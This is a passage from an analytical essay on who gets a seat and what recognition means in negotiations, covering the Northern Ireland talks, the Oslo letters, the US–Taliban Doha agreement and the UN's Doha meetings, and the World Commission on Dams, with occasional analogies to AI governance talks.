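In December 1993 the British and Irish governments issued a joint declaration accepting that the people of Ireland had a right to self-determination, subject to the consent of the people of Northern Ireland. McBride, Murray and colleagues, in *Northern Ireland Downing Street Joint Declaration (1993)*, credit the declaration with preparing the way for a ceasefire and for Sinn Féin's entry into talks. The IRA announced a ceasefire on 31 August 1994. The main loyalist paramilitaries, who had fought on the unionist side, followed in October.

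### Weapons first or talks first

Talks did not begin straight after the ceasefires. Statewatch's *NI* notes that the British government and the unionists wanted the IRA to hand in some weapons first. Republicans answered that nobody had asked for this before the ceasefire and that the IRA would never have stopped fighting if anyone had. In November 1995 the British and Irish governments referred the dispute to three outsiders: George Mitchell, a former US senator; John de Chastelain, a Canadian general; and Harri Holkeri, a former prime minister of Finland.

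The International Body on Arms Decommissioning (1996) concluded that the paramilitaries would not give up any weapons before talks. The parties close to the paramilitaries on both sides said so, as did most other witnesses, including many who wished it were otherwise. The body suggested that some disarmament take place during the talks. To make disarmament less humiliating, it proposed that armed groups be allowed to destroy their own weapons while an independent commission checked, and that nobody be prosecuted for possessing those weapons.

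To reassure those who had wanted weapons first, the report proposed that every party to the talks commit itself to what became known as the Mitchell Principles:

1. to resolve political issues by democratic and exclusively peaceful means;
2. to bring about the total disarmament of all paramilitary organisations;
3. to let an independent commission verify that disarmament;
4. to renounce force, or the threat of it, as a way of influencing the talks, and to oppose its use by anyone else;
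5. to abide by any agreement, and to use only democratic and peaceful methods in trying to change parts of it;
6. to urge an end to "punishment" killings and beatings, and to take effective steps to prevent them.

All six Mitchell Principles concern how a party behaves. Sinn Féin could accept them and still want a united Ireland, and the fifth assumes that some parties would keep trying to change the result. The talks' *Rules of Procedure as Adopted Unanimously 29 July 1996* (1996) added a without-prejudice clause, under which taking part did not affect any party's commitment to pursuing its preferred outcome peacefully.

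A test of aims would have required Sinn Féin to accept the consent principle before entering, conceding the main point before discussing it. It had already refused. According to the *Draft Summary Record of Opening Plenary Session* (1997) for 23 July, the Alliance Party, which is neither unionist nor nationalist, recalled that Sinn Féin had never signed up to the joint declaration of 1993. Others had therefore looked for a different sign of good faith, and weapons became that sign. Conduct is also easier to check than aims, since a bombing leaves evidence and a party can lie about what it wants. An AI forum would apply the same kind of test if it excluded protest groups for endorsing violence but not for wanting a permanent ban.

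Sinn Féin committed itself to the principles in September 1997, but two days later the IRA said publicly that it had problems with parts of them. The governments still had to judge how far to hold a party responsible for the conduct of an armed organisation that it claimed was separate.

### An election for seats at the table

The Mitchell Principles did not establish whether a party represented anyone. The Mitchell report had mentioned a broadly acceptable election as a possible way to build confidence. John Major, the British prime minister, took up the idea at once, and nationalists saw it as another delay. On 9 February 1996 the IRA ended its ceasefire with a bomb in London's Docklands that killed two people. According to ARK, an online archive on Northern Ireland, some people believe the election plan contributed to the end of the ceasefire.

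The vote took place on 30 May. Each of 18 constituencies elected five representatives, and the ten parties with the most votes overall received two more each. Four parties won seats only through this top-up. Two of them, the Progressive Unionist Party (PUP) and the Ulster Democratic Party (UDP), were close to loyalist paramilitaries. The others were the new Northern Ireland Women's Coalition and a Labour group that had won 6,425 votes, less than 1 per cent. The cut-off at ten parties was arbitrary, but it brought in the people with most influence over the loyalist gunmen.

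Sinn Féin won 15.5 per cent of the vote and 17 seats, enough to qualify for the talks on votes. When the talks opened on 10 June, however, the governments kept it out for failing the test of conduct, because the IRA was fighting again.

Only elected delegates could represent a party at formal meetings, and written submissions from other groups had no status. A civic group that wanted to take part had to win votes, as the Women's Coalition had done.

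### Sufficient consensus

Parties that distrusted one another this much were unlikely to agree unanimously on anything important. The rules required the chairman to seek unanimity first, by consulting, setting up a working group or, if the participants agreed, asking experts for advice. If that failed, he could propose that a decision pass by sufficient consensus. South Africa's negotiators had used the same test in their constitutional talks a few years earlier, where in practice it meant agreement between the African National Congress and the white government.

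In Northern Ireland the definition was exact. The parties supporting a proposal had to:

- have won, between them, a majority of the valid votes cast on 30 May 1996;
- represent a majority of the unionist community and a majority of the nationalist community;
- make up a majority of the participating parties.

Both governments also had to agree, except on Northern Ireland's internal government, which the Irish government had no part in negotiating.

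The ground rules published before the talks, reproduced in PA-X's *Ground Rules for Substantive All-Party Negotiations*, already promised a clear majority in both communities. Counting parties helped the small ones. In *Sufficiency of Consensus*, a paper of 9 June 1996, the Northern Ireland Women's Coalition had complained that equal seats meant little if the big parties could always outvote the rest. It asked for a threshold of seven or eight parties, but the final rule required only a majority of parties.

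The rule soon constrained the governments as well. A new British government took office in May 1997 and told the House of Commons that it wanted Sinn Féin in the political process (Hansard, 1997). The IRA restored its ceasefire on 20 July. Three days later the participants in the talks voted on how to handle weapons. The three largest unionist parties, the Ulster Unionist Party (UUP), the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) and the small UK Unionist Party (UKUP), put forward 28 proposals between them, and all failed. The three parties had won nearly nine-tenths of the unionist vote, but no nationalist party supported them.

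The governments' joint paper failed too, because the same three parties opposed it and the two loyalist parties abstained. In *No surprise at unionist veto* (1997), a report in the republican newspaper An Phoblacht, Sinn Féin's Mitchel McLaughlin complained that people were trying to veto the peace process. He was right that unionists had a veto, but the rule also gave nationalists one.

The DUP then accused the British government of surrendering to Sinn Féin and walked out, and the UKUP followed. They could not vote Sinn Féin out, because the law that set up the talks left admission to the British government. Mitchell, who chaired the talks, told them he could not instruct the government on how to use its powers. If the parties had controlled admission under sufficient consensus, the unionists could have kept Sinn Féin out indefinitely.

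### A decision that Sinn Féin opposed

Sinn Féin entered the talks on 15 September 1997. Nine days later the parties voted on a motion to begin negotiating in earnest. Section 2(b) of the motion committed every delegation to work for the compromise on weapons and endorsed what the two governments had said about consent. Sinn Féin voted against the section because it thought the wording would let unionists use the weapons issue to block the talks. The *Summary Record of Opening Plenary Session* (1997) for that evening lists how each party voted, and ARK gives each party's share of the 1996 vote.

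| Party | Community | Share of 1996 vote (%) | Vote on 2(b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UUP | Unionist | 24.17 | For |
| DUP | Unionist | 18.80 | Absent |
| UKUP | Unionist | 3.69 | Absent |
| PUP | Unionist | 3.47 | For |
| UDP | Unionist | 2.22 | For |
| SDLP | Nationalist | 21.36 | For |
| Sinn Féin | Nationalist | 15.47 | Against |
| Alliance | Neither | 6.54 | For |
| Women's Coalition | Neither | 1.03 | For |
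| Labour | Neither | 0.85 | For |

The rules do not say how to measure support within a community, but the parties' votes in the election are the obvious guide. On that basis the section passed every test:

- **All voters:** the supporting parties had won 59.6 per cent of the vote.
- **Unionists:** the UUP, PUP and UDP had won 29.86 of the unionist parties' 52.35 percentage points, or 57 per cent.
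- **Nationalists:** the SDLP had won 21.36 of the nationalist parties' 36.83 points, or 58 per cent.
- **Parties:** seven of the ten elected parties voted in favour.
- **Governments:** both voted in favour.

British officials had made a similar calculation that morning. May (1997), in *Note for the Record*, says the motion could pass without the UDP if the PUP and all the other small parties supported it. It would then have had the support of six of the ten parties and 52.8 per cent of the unionist vote, just enough on both counts.

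With these vote shares, the rule gave a veto to the more moderate of the two main parties in each community and withheld it from the harder-line one. Nothing could pass without the SDLP, because Sinn Féin had only 42 per cent of the nationalist vote. After the DUP and UKUP walked out, nothing could pass without the UUP either. The two parties that left had 43 per cent of the unionist vote, but the talks continued without them. The rule would have been a poor design if the moderates had lacked enough support to win their communities' agreement.

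Sinn Féin stayed in the talks after losing the vote on the section about weapons. The Irish government had not wanted to force the party to oppose the whole motion, so the two governments arranged a separate vote on each section, and Sinn Féin supported every other section. May also records the view that the decision would bind Sinn Féin if it remained in the talks. The party could tell its supporters that it had resisted the weapons section, while the UUP told reporters that Sinn Féin had been "marginalised".

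### In the same room but not on speaking terms

The UUP, led by David Trimble, had to negotiate alongside Sinn Féin without seeming to accept it. Sinn Féin was at the table on 17 September. The UUP entered the building that day with the two loyalist parties, but the *Summary Record of Opening Plenary Session* (1997) for that day lists no unionist party as present. The UUP first sat down with Sinn Féin on 23 September, to present a formal demand for Sinn Féin's expulsion. This let the UUP attend as an accuser, though the governments rejected the demand the next day.

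The rules helped by requiring everyone to address all remarks to the chairman. A unionist delegate could answer an argument Adams had just made by speaking to Mitchell or Holkeri, without speaking to Adams.

Much of the real bargaining took place in smaller meetings. On 24 September, according to May, the UUP refused to support an Irish draft on consent because it thought supporting it would mean agreeing to negotiate Northern Ireland's place in the United Kingdom. UUP delegates saw the British minister responsible for Northern Ireland several times that day, consulted the loyalist parties, and settled the wording at a meeting with the SDLP. The Irish government kept in touch with Sinn Féin. This resembled the old back channel, with moderate nationalists and Irish officials as intermediaries, but everyone now knew about it.

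The UUP could avoid talking directly to Sinn Féin for months because the sufficient consensus rule did not require Sinn Féin's vote. The UUP needed an agreement with the SDLP, and Sinn Féin then had to decide whether to accept it. Trimble and Adams first met directly in September 1998, five months after the Good Friday Agreement.

### Two suspensions and an agreement

Early in 1998 the governments had to enforce the test of conduct. In January the UDP left the talks shortly before the governments could expel it. The loyalist paramilitaries close to the party had admitted a part in killing Catholics. In February the governments excluded Sinn Féin after the police blamed the IRA for two killings. They allowed each party back within about a month.

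Permanent expulsion would have taken away an armed group's main reason to return to its ceasefire, and having no penalty would have made the principles meaningless. Excluding a party for a few weeks avoided both problems, though many people thought it a very light penalty for murder. It also helped that the governments had applied the rule to a loyalist party before they applied it to Sinn Féin.

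The parties reached the Good Friday Agreement on 10 April 1998. It created a government in which unionists and nationalists would share power, and bodies linking the two parts of Ireland. Under the agreement, Northern Ireland would remain in the United Kingdom unless a majority there voted to leave. Sinn Féin had been able to enter the talks without accepting this principle. It supported the agreement once it was also offered prisoner releases, policing reforms and a share of power in return.

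The agreement also dealt with the dispute over who could decide. On 22 May, 71 per cent of voters in Northern Ireland and 94 per cent in the Republic voted in favour. Republicans could regard the votes as the first act of self-determination by the whole island since 1918, while unionists could point out that Northern Ireland had voted separately and given its own consent.

The DUP had walked out of the talks, which made the agreement easier to reach in 1998 but harder to carry out. The party campaigned against the agreement and overtook the UUP in 2003. The power-sharing government collapsed more than once, partly because the IRA did not finish disarming until 2005. The DUP did not agree to share power with Sinn Féin until 2007.

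### Does wider inclusion make peace last?

Northern Ireland's experience supports including an armed group's political allies in talks, but the talks that produced the agreement did not include everyone. Two larger studies examine whether wider participation helps in general.

In *Anchoring the Peace* (2012), the political scientist Desirée Nilsson studied how long peace lasted after 83 agreements signed in civil wars between 1989 and 2004. She compared accords that included civil society, such as churches, women's groups and trade unions, with those that did not. The risk that peace would fail was 64 per cent lower where civil society was included. If half of a set of accords would otherwise fail within some period, only about 22 per cent would fail if the risk were 64 per cent lower throughout.

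Thania Paffenholz, who studies peace processes, led a project that used detailed case studies to compare 40 negotiations over peace or political transition held since about 1990. Participation ranged from a seat at the table to consultations, referendums and mass protest. Her team found that adding participants achieved little by itself. Negotiations more often produced agreements, and the parties more often carried them out, when the added groups had real influence over the process. This fits the complaints from civil society after the UN Global Dialogue in Geneva, where organisations had seats but little effect on the result.

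Both findings face a selection problem. Governments and rebels largely choose whom to admit, and they may admit more groups only when a settlement is already likely. Leaders who fear that talks will collapse have good reason to keep them small and secret. Peace would then last longer after inclusive talks even if inclusion had no effect. Researchers can adjust for factors such as the length of a war or its death toll, but they have no good measure of how much the leaders wanted to settle. Paffenholz's emphasis on influence does not solve this problem, because outsiders probably gain influence more easily when the main parties already want a deal.

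The effect of including Sinn Féin in the Belfast talks is hard to separate from that of other changes. The parties argued mostly about procedure and weapons during the year without Sinn Féin, then reached an agreement within seven months of its arrival. But by then the IRA had stopped fighting, Britain had a new government with a large majority, and the two unionist parties most opposed to compromise had left. The stronger evidence for inclusion comes from before Sinn Féin joined. Republicans wanted a seat at the talks, which gave them a reason to restore the ceasefire in July 1997 and to keep it so they would not lose their place. Offering a seat only influences groups that want to take part.

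## Oslo and Doha: recognition granted and recognition withheld

Unionists and republicans negotiated in Belfast without first accepting each other's claims. Kelman thought that enemies fighting over national existence could not do this, and two other peace processes test his view more directly. Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), the main body of the Palestinian national movement, exchanged letters of recognition in September 1993, days before they signed the first Oslo accord. The United States signed an agreement with the Taliban in Doha, Qatar, in February 2020, but stated on every page that it did not recognise them.

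### A delegation inside a delegation

Israel considered the PLO a terrorist organisation, and from 1986 Israelis who met its officials risked prison. The PLO's charter, the Palestinian Covenant of 1968, denied Israel's right to exist. When the United States and the Soviet Union convened a peace conference in Madrid in October 1991, they had to find a way for Palestinians to attend without the PLO.

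The parties settled on a joint Jordanian–Palestinian delegation. Israel accepted Jordan as a state, so Palestinians could sit beside the Jordanians without Israel having to say whom they represented. Israel also insisted that the Palestinian members come from the West Bank and Gaza, not from East Jerusalem or abroad, and have no formal tie to the PLO. In practice, as everyone involved knew, the Palestinian members took guidance from PLO headquarters in Tunis.

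This was adequate for a conference of speeches but less useful for bargaining. When the talks moved to Washington that December, the Palestinians wanted to meet the Israelis separately, and the Israelis wanted to meet the joint delegation. The heads of the delegations argued about it for days in a State Department corridor. Even after they compromised, the Israelis were negotiating with people who could not make commitments on behalf of the organisation that instructed them.

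### Academics first, then officials

In January 1993 Israel's parliament repealed its ban on contact with the PLO. That same week two Israeli academics, Yair Hirschfeld and Ron Pundak, met Ahmed Qurei, a senior PLO official, in the Norwegian town of Sarpsborg. Terje Rød-Larsen, who ran a Norwegian research institute, hosted them with his government's support. Israel's deputy foreign minister knew about the meeting, but the government could have disowned the academics if the press had found out. The PLO took more of a risk by sending an official.

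The three men and their colleagues had a draft declaration by March. In May Israel sent the head of its foreign ministry, Uri Savir, and a government lawyer soon joined him. The negotiators initialled a Declaration of Principles in Oslo on 20 August. It provided for Palestinian self-government in parts of the West Bank and Gaza for up to five years, and postponed the questions of Jerusalem, refugees, settlements and borders.

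Israeli negotiators raised mutual recognition over the summer, but the two sides settled it only after initialling the declaration. According to UN Peacemaker's *Israel-PLO Mutual Recognition* (1993), a collection of the documents, they negotiated recognition in Paris and Oslo in the days before the signing. The main issue was Israel's demand that the PLO renounce terrorism. Norway's foreign minister, Johan Jørgen Holst, carried the letter from PLO chairman Yasser Arafat to Israel. Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin signed his reply on 10 September, three days before the ceremony in Washington.

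The declaration still used the formula from Madrid, describing the Palestinian signatories as a team within the Jordanian–Palestinian delegation. Arafat's aides got the PLO's name into that description only on the morning of the ceremony.

### Two unequal letters

The letters recognised different things.

| Subject | Arafat to Rabin | Rabin to Arafat |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Israel's right "to exist in peace and security" | The PLO as "the representative of the Palestinian people" |
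| A Palestinian state | No mention | No mention |
| Violence | Renounces terrorism and takes responsibility for the conduct of PLO members | No undertaking |
| Earlier positions | Declares parts of the Covenant invalid and promises to submit changes to the Palestinian National Council | No change |
| Negotiations | Will settle all remaining issues by negotiation | Will begin negotiations with the PLO |

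The PLO recognised Israel as a state, but Israel recognised the PLO only as the representative of the Palestinian people. This gave the PLO standing in the negotiations without committing Israel to any outcome. Rabin's one-sentence reply presented recognition as a response to the PLO's commitments. *Israeli-Palestinian Mutual Recognition*, an encyclopedia entry, says Israel recognised the PLO as the "legitimate representative" of the Palestinians, but the word "legitimate" is not in Rabin's letter. The letter also omits "sole", although Arab governments had called the PLO the "sole legitimate representative" since 1974.

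Arafat also wrote to Holst, promising to call publicly on Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza to reject violence. By addressing the promise to Norway, he probably avoided appearing to end a Palestinian uprising on Israel's orders.

The imbalance reflected how badly the PLO needed a deal. It had lost much of its Arab funding by siding with Iraq in the Gulf crisis of 1990–91, and it feared losing support to the Islamist movement Hamas. Rabin, with a narrow majority in parliament, could hardly have offered a state, so insisting on equal recognition might have prevented any exchange of letters.

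### What the difference cost later

The interim period was supposed to end in 1999 with a permanent agreement. By then the PLO had given the recognition Israel wanted, while Israel could still grant or refuse a Palestinian state. Israel also had not promised to stop building settlements. The number of settlers in the West Bank, excluding East Jerusalem, rose from about 110,000 in 1993 to about 190,000 in 2000. A summit at Camp David failed in July 2000, and a second Palestinian uprising began that September.

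Even the PLO's side of the exchange took years to complete. ECF's *Exchange of Letters on Israel-PLO Mutual Recognition (1993)* notes that the invalidation of the Covenant's clauses was later endorsed. The Palestinian National Council voted for the change in 1996, but Israel doubted that the vote was sufficient, and Palestinian delegates reaffirmed the change in 1998 in front of President Clinton.

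Both sides later reopened the terms. From 2009 Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, wanted the Palestinians to recognise Israel as the nation-state of the Jewish people, and they replied that they had already recognised Israel in 1993. In 2018 a PLO council called for suspending that recognition until Israel recognised a Palestinian state, but the leadership did not do so. In July 2024 Israel's parliament voted 68 to 9 against the creation of a Palestinian state.

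Recognising one representative also left groups outside the PLO unbound by its commitments. Arafat had taken responsibility for "PLO elements and personnel", but Hamas was not a member and began a campaign of suicide bombings. After Hamas won the Palestinian election of 2006, the United States, the European Union, Russia and the UN made recognition of Israel one of their conditions for dealing with a Hamas government. Hamas refused. These conditions also required Hamas to give up a central aim before talks began, whereas the Mitchell Principles had required Sinn Féin only to change its methods.

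The letters were only one cause of what followed. An Israeli opponent of the accords murdered Rabin in 1995, and bombings and settlement building destroyed trust on both sides. Balanced letters would have faced the same opponents, but they would have given Palestinian leaders more to defend than a promise of further talks.

### Eighteen disclaimers

In June 2013 the Taliban opened an office in Doha for peace talks and put up a flag and a plaque reading "Islamic Emirate of Afghanistan", the name of their former government. President Hamid Karzai saw the office as a rival embassy and refused to take part. Qatar had the plaque removed, but the talks still did not go ahead.

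The Trump administration tried again to negotiate with the Taliban in 2018. *The Politics of Recognition, Armed Non-State Actors, and Conflict Transformation* (Pfeifer, Geis and Clément, 2022), a research report on how governments deal with armed groups, describes unofficial talks that summer and official ones from 2019. The Taliban refused to sit with the Afghan government, which they called a "puppet regime", so Washington negotiated without it while the Taliban kept fighting.

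*Letter dated 6 March 2020 from the Permanent Representative* (Craft, 2020), which the American ambassador sent to the Security Council, reproduces the full agreement of 29 February 2020. The agreement uses the Taliban's chosen name but each time adds the words "which is not recognized by the United States as a state" and says that the group is known as the Taliban. This wording appears 18 times, including twice under the signatures.

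The disclaimer is slightly imprecise because it refers to a state. Afghanistan was already a state and a UN member, and the Taliban claimed to be its government. The Taliban also promised not to issue visas, passports or other legal documents to anyone who threatened the United States, and to handle asylum seekers according to international migration law. These promises are hard to square with the disclaimer, since governments normally issue such documents and handle asylum seekers. The disclaimer protected Washington's legal position, but the promises made it clear that Washington expected the Taliban to govern.

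The United States promised to withdraw all foreign forces within 14 months, starting with a reduction to 8,600 American troops within 135 days. In return, the Taliban promised to stop al-Qaeda and others from using Afghan soil to threaten the United States and its allies. The agreement left the future government and a permanent ceasefire to negotiations among Afghans, which were to begin on 10 March.

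### Talks among Afghans

The agreement also included a promise on behalf of the Afghan government, which was absent and had not signed. Up to 5,000 Taliban prisoners, whom that government held, and up to 1,000 prisoners from the other side were to be released before the Afghan talks began.

Washington and Kabul issued a separate declaration on the same day. It described the Islamic Republic of Afghanistan as a sovereign state recognised by the United States, but on prisoners it provided only for a discussion of whether large releases were feasible. The two texts issued that day therefore differed over whether 5,000 prisoners would be released, and President Ashraf Ghani said the next day that he had not committed to releasing them. By contrast, the two texts that Washington and Beijing published in September 2026 differed mainly over a name.

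The dispute delayed the talks by six months. Under American pressure, Ghani released most of the prisoners in stages, and an assembly of Afghan notables approved the release of the last 400 in August. The Afghan government had given up its main bargaining chip before the talks opened on 12 September, without getting a ceasefire in return. An American-Chinese pause that set limits for Taiwan's chip factories without Taipei's consent could face the same problem.

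The two Afghan delegations then took until December to agree on procedure, partly because the Taliban objected to a preamble that named the Afghan government. The United States, which was leaving Afghanistan, had solved this problem with a disclaimer of recognition repeated 18 times, but it was harder to solve for two parties that each claimed to be the country's only government.

The talks between the Afghan government and the Taliban made little progress on substantive issues. In April 2021 President Biden announced that American troops would leave by 11 September, whatever the state of the talks, and the Taliban refused to attend a conference planned in Istanbul. The Taliban took Kabul on 15 August.

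### Why the republic fell

One explanation mainly blames the Doha agreement. In 2022 SIGAR, the US government's watchdog on Afghan reconstruction, concluded that the most important factor in the collapse of the Afghan forces was the American decision to withdraw troops and contractors. That decision began with the agreement, and Biden then confirmed it. Afghan troops relied on American air support, and foreign contractors maintained their aircraft. Many soldiers also took the agreement to mean that the United States had abandoned their government, and Taliban commanders used this to persuade local units to surrender.

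Others emphasise the republic's own failings. Commanders drew pay for soldiers who did not exist, and corruption left troops short of food and ammunition. Ghani and his rival Abdullah Abdullah held competing inaugurations nine days after the Doha signing. Zalmay Khalilzad, who negotiated the agreement for the United States, has said that Afghan leaders did not take the chance of a settlement seriously and that Ghani's flight from Kabul ruined a last attempt at an orderly transfer of power.

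American politicians argue mainly about who mishandled the withdrawal. Biden said that he had inherited the agreement and that breaking it would have meant a new war with the Taliban. Trump's supporters answer that the withdrawal was conditional and that Biden dropped the conditions. The agreement's text only partly supports them. It calls its four parts "interrelated", but it ties the final withdrawal to the Taliban's promises about threats to the United States and its allies, not to progress in the talks with Kabul. Strictly enforcing those promises would still have left the Afghan government with little protection.

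These explanations partly fit together, since a corrupt army is more likely to collapse when its ally leaves. The effect of excluding Kabul is harder to isolate, because the document that excluded it also set the date for withdrawal. Pfeifer and colleagues think sidelining the government had a huge impact, and they read the escalation of 2021 as a sign of how fragile the limited acceptance between Washington and the Taliban had been. They also credit the talks with keeping communication open while the Taliban took power. A seat at the talks would probably have got Kabul better terms on prisoners and a ceasefire, but it would not have given the government a better army, and the Taliban might have refused to negotiate at all.

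### The UN's meetings in Doha

Once the Taliban governed Afghanistan, other countries had to deal with them on aid, drugs and terrorism. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, convened special envoys in Doha in May 2023 without the Taliban. That December the Security Council called for a UN envoy to promote the recommendations of an independent assessment, particularly on gender and human rights. Russia and China abstained, according to RFE/RL's *UN Security Council Calls For Afghan Special Envoy*. The Taliban rejected the idea of an envoy.

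The UN invited the Taliban to the next meeting, in February 2024. TRT World's *Afghanistan special envoys meet in Qatar's capital city Doha* reports, citing an unnamed diplomat, that the Taliban would attend only if they were Afghanistan's sole representative, with no Afghan civil society present, and could meet the Secretary-General. The first condition would have given them much of what recognition would. The UN refused, and the envoys met Afghan civil society, including women, without the Taliban.

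The UN gave way and held the third meeting, on 30 June and 1 July 2024, without Afghan civil society representatives at the table. The envoys heard from them separately on 2 July. The Taliban sent five people, led by their spokesman, Zabihullah Mujahid. The formal agenda covered drugs and the private sector but not the ban on girls' secondary education.

Rosemary DiCarlo, the UN's political chief, chaired the meeting and defended this arrangement. She said that the Taliban would not sit across the table from civil society in that format, that envoys had raised women's rights with them anyway, and that the meeting did not amount to recognition. Human Rights Watch had warned beforehand that excluding women risked legitimising the Taliban's abuses and damaging the UN's credibility. Some Afghan women refused to attend the separate session.

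Parties in separate rooms can still be heard. In Seoul in 1991, Korean officials carried proposals between the Chinese and Taiwanese delegations until both agreed. In Doha, however, civil society had no proposal under negotiation and no way to delay one. The UN got the Taliban to attend by letting them decide which other Afghans would be in the room, and a forum that makes this concession once will find it hard to refuse the next time.

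The meeting led to regular work through two working groups, one on drugs and one on the private sector, according to Ariana News' *Qatar participates in OIC contact group preparatory meeting on Afghanistan*. Georgette Gagnon, acting head of the UN mission in Afghanistan, credited the groups with better exchanges between experts, more transparency and additional resources (Gagnon (2026), in *Briefing to the United Nations Security Council*). She also reported that farmers grew opium poppy on 10,200 hectares in 2025, a fifth less than the year before. But the Taliban had banned the crop in April 2022, before the UN process began, so the meetings deserve little credit for the decline.

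The UN has obtained almost nothing on rights. Since September 2025 the Taliban have barred the UN's own Afghan female employees from its offices. A UN roadmap from late 2025 offers Afghanistan a return to the international community if it meets its obligations. According to KabulNow (2025), Gagnon said the aim was not to reintegrate the country "under the de facto authorities as they currently are".

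DiCarlo visited Kabul in January 2026 and proposed adding other subjects to the talks, while the Taliban's foreign minister asked for an end to banking restrictions and the release of frozen central bank assets (Ariana News' *Afghan FM, UN Political Chief discuss engagement, Doha process in Kabul*). Neither side had obtained much by September. Mujahid said the process had not met its objectives, and nobody had announced a date for a fourth meeting (Prokerala's *Doha process*, 2026). Gagnon told the Security Council the same month that she had seen no meaningful progress on women's rights, exclusionary government or terrorist groups (Khaama Press' *UNAMA Acting Chief Says Afghanistan Still Faces Major Human Rights, Security Challenges*). In October, at a meeting of donors in Doha, a Qatari minister urged them not to let technical cooperation replace the political process (Khaama Press' *Afghanistan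 Coordination Group Meets in Doha*).

The UN still insists that "engagement is not endorsement of the current regime", as Gagnon said in June. Kazakhstan's ambassador told the Council in September that isolation was not sustainable (Qazinform's *Kazakhstan supports pragmatic engagement with Afghanistan at UN Security Council*). Guterres suggested in 2021 that withholding recognition was the only leverage other countries had over the Taliban's treatment of human rights. Five years later, that leverage looks weak. The Taliban want recognition, but their leaders evidently value their policies on women more, and in July 2025 Russia recognised their government without waiting for those policies to change.

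### Limited and full recognition

Pfeifer and colleagues distinguish thin recognition, in which each side accepts that the other exists as an independent party and has a right to go on existing, from thick recognition, in which each side understands and respects the other's defining features. The terms correspond roughly to limited and full recognition. The distinction helps explain why the same contact can look like a large concession to one observer and a trivial one to another.

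Governments usually move from withholding recognition to granting it by degrees. They may first admit that an armed group is a party to the conflict, then meet it informally, and then invite it to formal talks. Finally, they may accept it as a political authority that represents a group of people and can make binding decisions. Colombia went most of the way with the FARC guerrillas, who signed a peace deal in 2016 and became a legal political party. A government can also stop or go back at any point.

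By this measure Israel went quite far in 1993, since it accepted the PLO as the representative of the Palestinian people. But it did not accept the Palestinians' central claim about themselves, that they were a nation entitled to a state. The United States went less far with the Taliban. It only held formal talks and signed an agreement with them.

Limited recognition is easier to grant, but it doesn't remove the parties' distrust. Pfeifer and colleagues point out that the Taliban and the Americans still regarded each other as enemies while they negotiated. Limited recognition can also harm those left out. In South Sudan, mediators invited the largest opposition movement to the talks and treated all the other armed groups as a single party. This helped bring about a peace accord and later a new war.

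Full recognition is riskier because it gives the group more. People who would have to live under its rule may lose rights, and the researchers see this danger in any settlement with al-Shabaab in Somalia. If armed groups win a share of government and peaceful ones do not, others learn that violence works. Leaders who change what their movement stands for may also lose their followers. The researchers cite an estimate that about 95 per cent of the IRA leadership's negotiations were with its own base.

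Refusing all recognition has dangers too. Once a government has called a group terrorist, the label is hard to remove and makes talks harder to justify. Pfeifer and colleagues conclude that no form of recognition reliably leads to peace or to escalation. They chose their examples to illustrate the possibilities, so the examples can't show how often each risk comes true.

### What remains of Kelman's thesis

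The Oslo negotiators finished their declaration three weeks before the leaders exchanged letters of recognition, which contradicts the claim that recognition has to come before bargaining. The case better fits a narrower claim, that leaders need some acknowledgement from the other side before they can sign an agreement in public and defend it at home.

A supporter of Kelman could reply that the PLO had already accepted Israel's existence in principle in 1988, and that the Israelis accepted the PLO in practice by sending anyone to meet Qurei. The point about 1988 is fair. But if meeting counts as recognition, nobody can negotiate without it, and no evidence could disprove Kelman's thesis.

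The failure of the Oslo process does not settle the matter either. Kelman wanted acceptance that affirmed both peoples' rights, but the letters affirmed only Israel's, so his supporters can say that Oslo failed because the recognition was incomplete. This is plausible, but bombings, settlements and Rabin's murder could also explain the failure, and there was no more balanced exchange of letters to compare with this one.

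The United States made a deal with the Taliban in Doha without recognising them, and the two sides carried out a good part of it. After that, the Taliban largely stopped attacking American troops, who left four months late. The Taliban were worse at keeping their promise about al-Qaeda, whose leader was at a house in Kabul when an American drone killed him in July 2022. The Doha case is at most weak evidence against Kelman, because neither party threatened the other's national existence.

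The Taliban and the Afghan republic were much closer to the kind of enemies he had in mind. They did not recognise each other and agreed on little beyond rules of procedure. But the Taliban were winning and knew the Americans were leaving, so they would have had little reason to compromise even with a government they recognised.

Northern Ireland is better evidence against the strict version of the thesis. Unionists and republicans had opposite national aims but still reached a settlement. The acceptance that Kelman thought they needed at the start came in the agreement itself, which treated both aims as legitimate and left the choice to voters. Parties that must live under shared institutions probably do need such acceptance by the time they sign, on terms that both can defend. Requiring it before AI talks begin would set a condition that neither Oslo nor Belfast met.

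## The World Commission on Dams: builders and opponents on one panel

Opponents of large dams and the companies that built them also began working together before either side had accepted the other's case. From 1998 to 2000, a leader of an Indian protest movement and the head of a large engineering company sat on the World Commission on Dams, and both signed its report. The movement's allies had demanded a moratorium on dams, much as PauseAI now demands one on training the most powerful AI systems. The commissioners reached agreement, but the governments that build most dams had never committed to following their advice.

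### Why builders and opponents agreed to talk

The world had about 45,000 large dams by 2000, according to the United Nations' *Report on World Dams Recommends Global Action* (2000). They provide electricity, irrigation and flood protection, but they have forced tens of millions of people to move. The best-known conflict was over the Sardar Sarovar dam on India's Narmada river. Water Power Magazine's *Revisiting the debate on large dams* recounts that the World Bank withdrew from the project in 1993, after fierce opposition and a critical independent review, and ended its support for Nepal's Arun 3 dam in 1995.

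Campaigners then began to challenge large dams in general. In the Manibeli Declaration of 1994, which took its name from a village that Sardar Sarovar would flood, 326 groups from 44 countries called for a moratorium on World Bank funding of large dams. They set three main conditions for lifting it:

- The Bank would set up a fund to pay reparations to people whom its dams had evicted.
- Communities facing displacement would have to give their informed consent.
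- People independent of the Bank would review every large dam it had funded.

In March 1997, dam-affected people and campaigners from 20 countries met in Curitiba, Brazil, and extended the demand to all large dams, whoever paid for them. They too wanted an international commission to review past projects, and wanted representatives of affected people to approve how it worked. The request for a review mattered because the Bank could grant it without stopping construction.

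The Bank had first tried to review itself. *A Watershed in Global Governance* (Dubash, Dupar and colleagues, 2001), an independent assessment of the commission, describes how the Bank's evaluation department reviewed documents on 50 of its dams and concluded that most had brought more benefits than costs. But by the Bank's newer social and environmental standards, the department judged 26 per cent unacceptable and 48 per cent only "potentially acceptable". That left 13 dams as clearly acceptable. The International Rivers Network, a Californian campaign group, publicised that figure after someone leaked the study. A senior water expert at the Bank later conceded that the Bank lacked the moral authority to make such judgements.

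The builders had commercial reasons to talk. Protests were delaying projects and raising their costs. Private companies were also taking on more of the work that governments used to do, and they wanted to know in advance what would make a dam acceptable.

### Gland and the fight over seats

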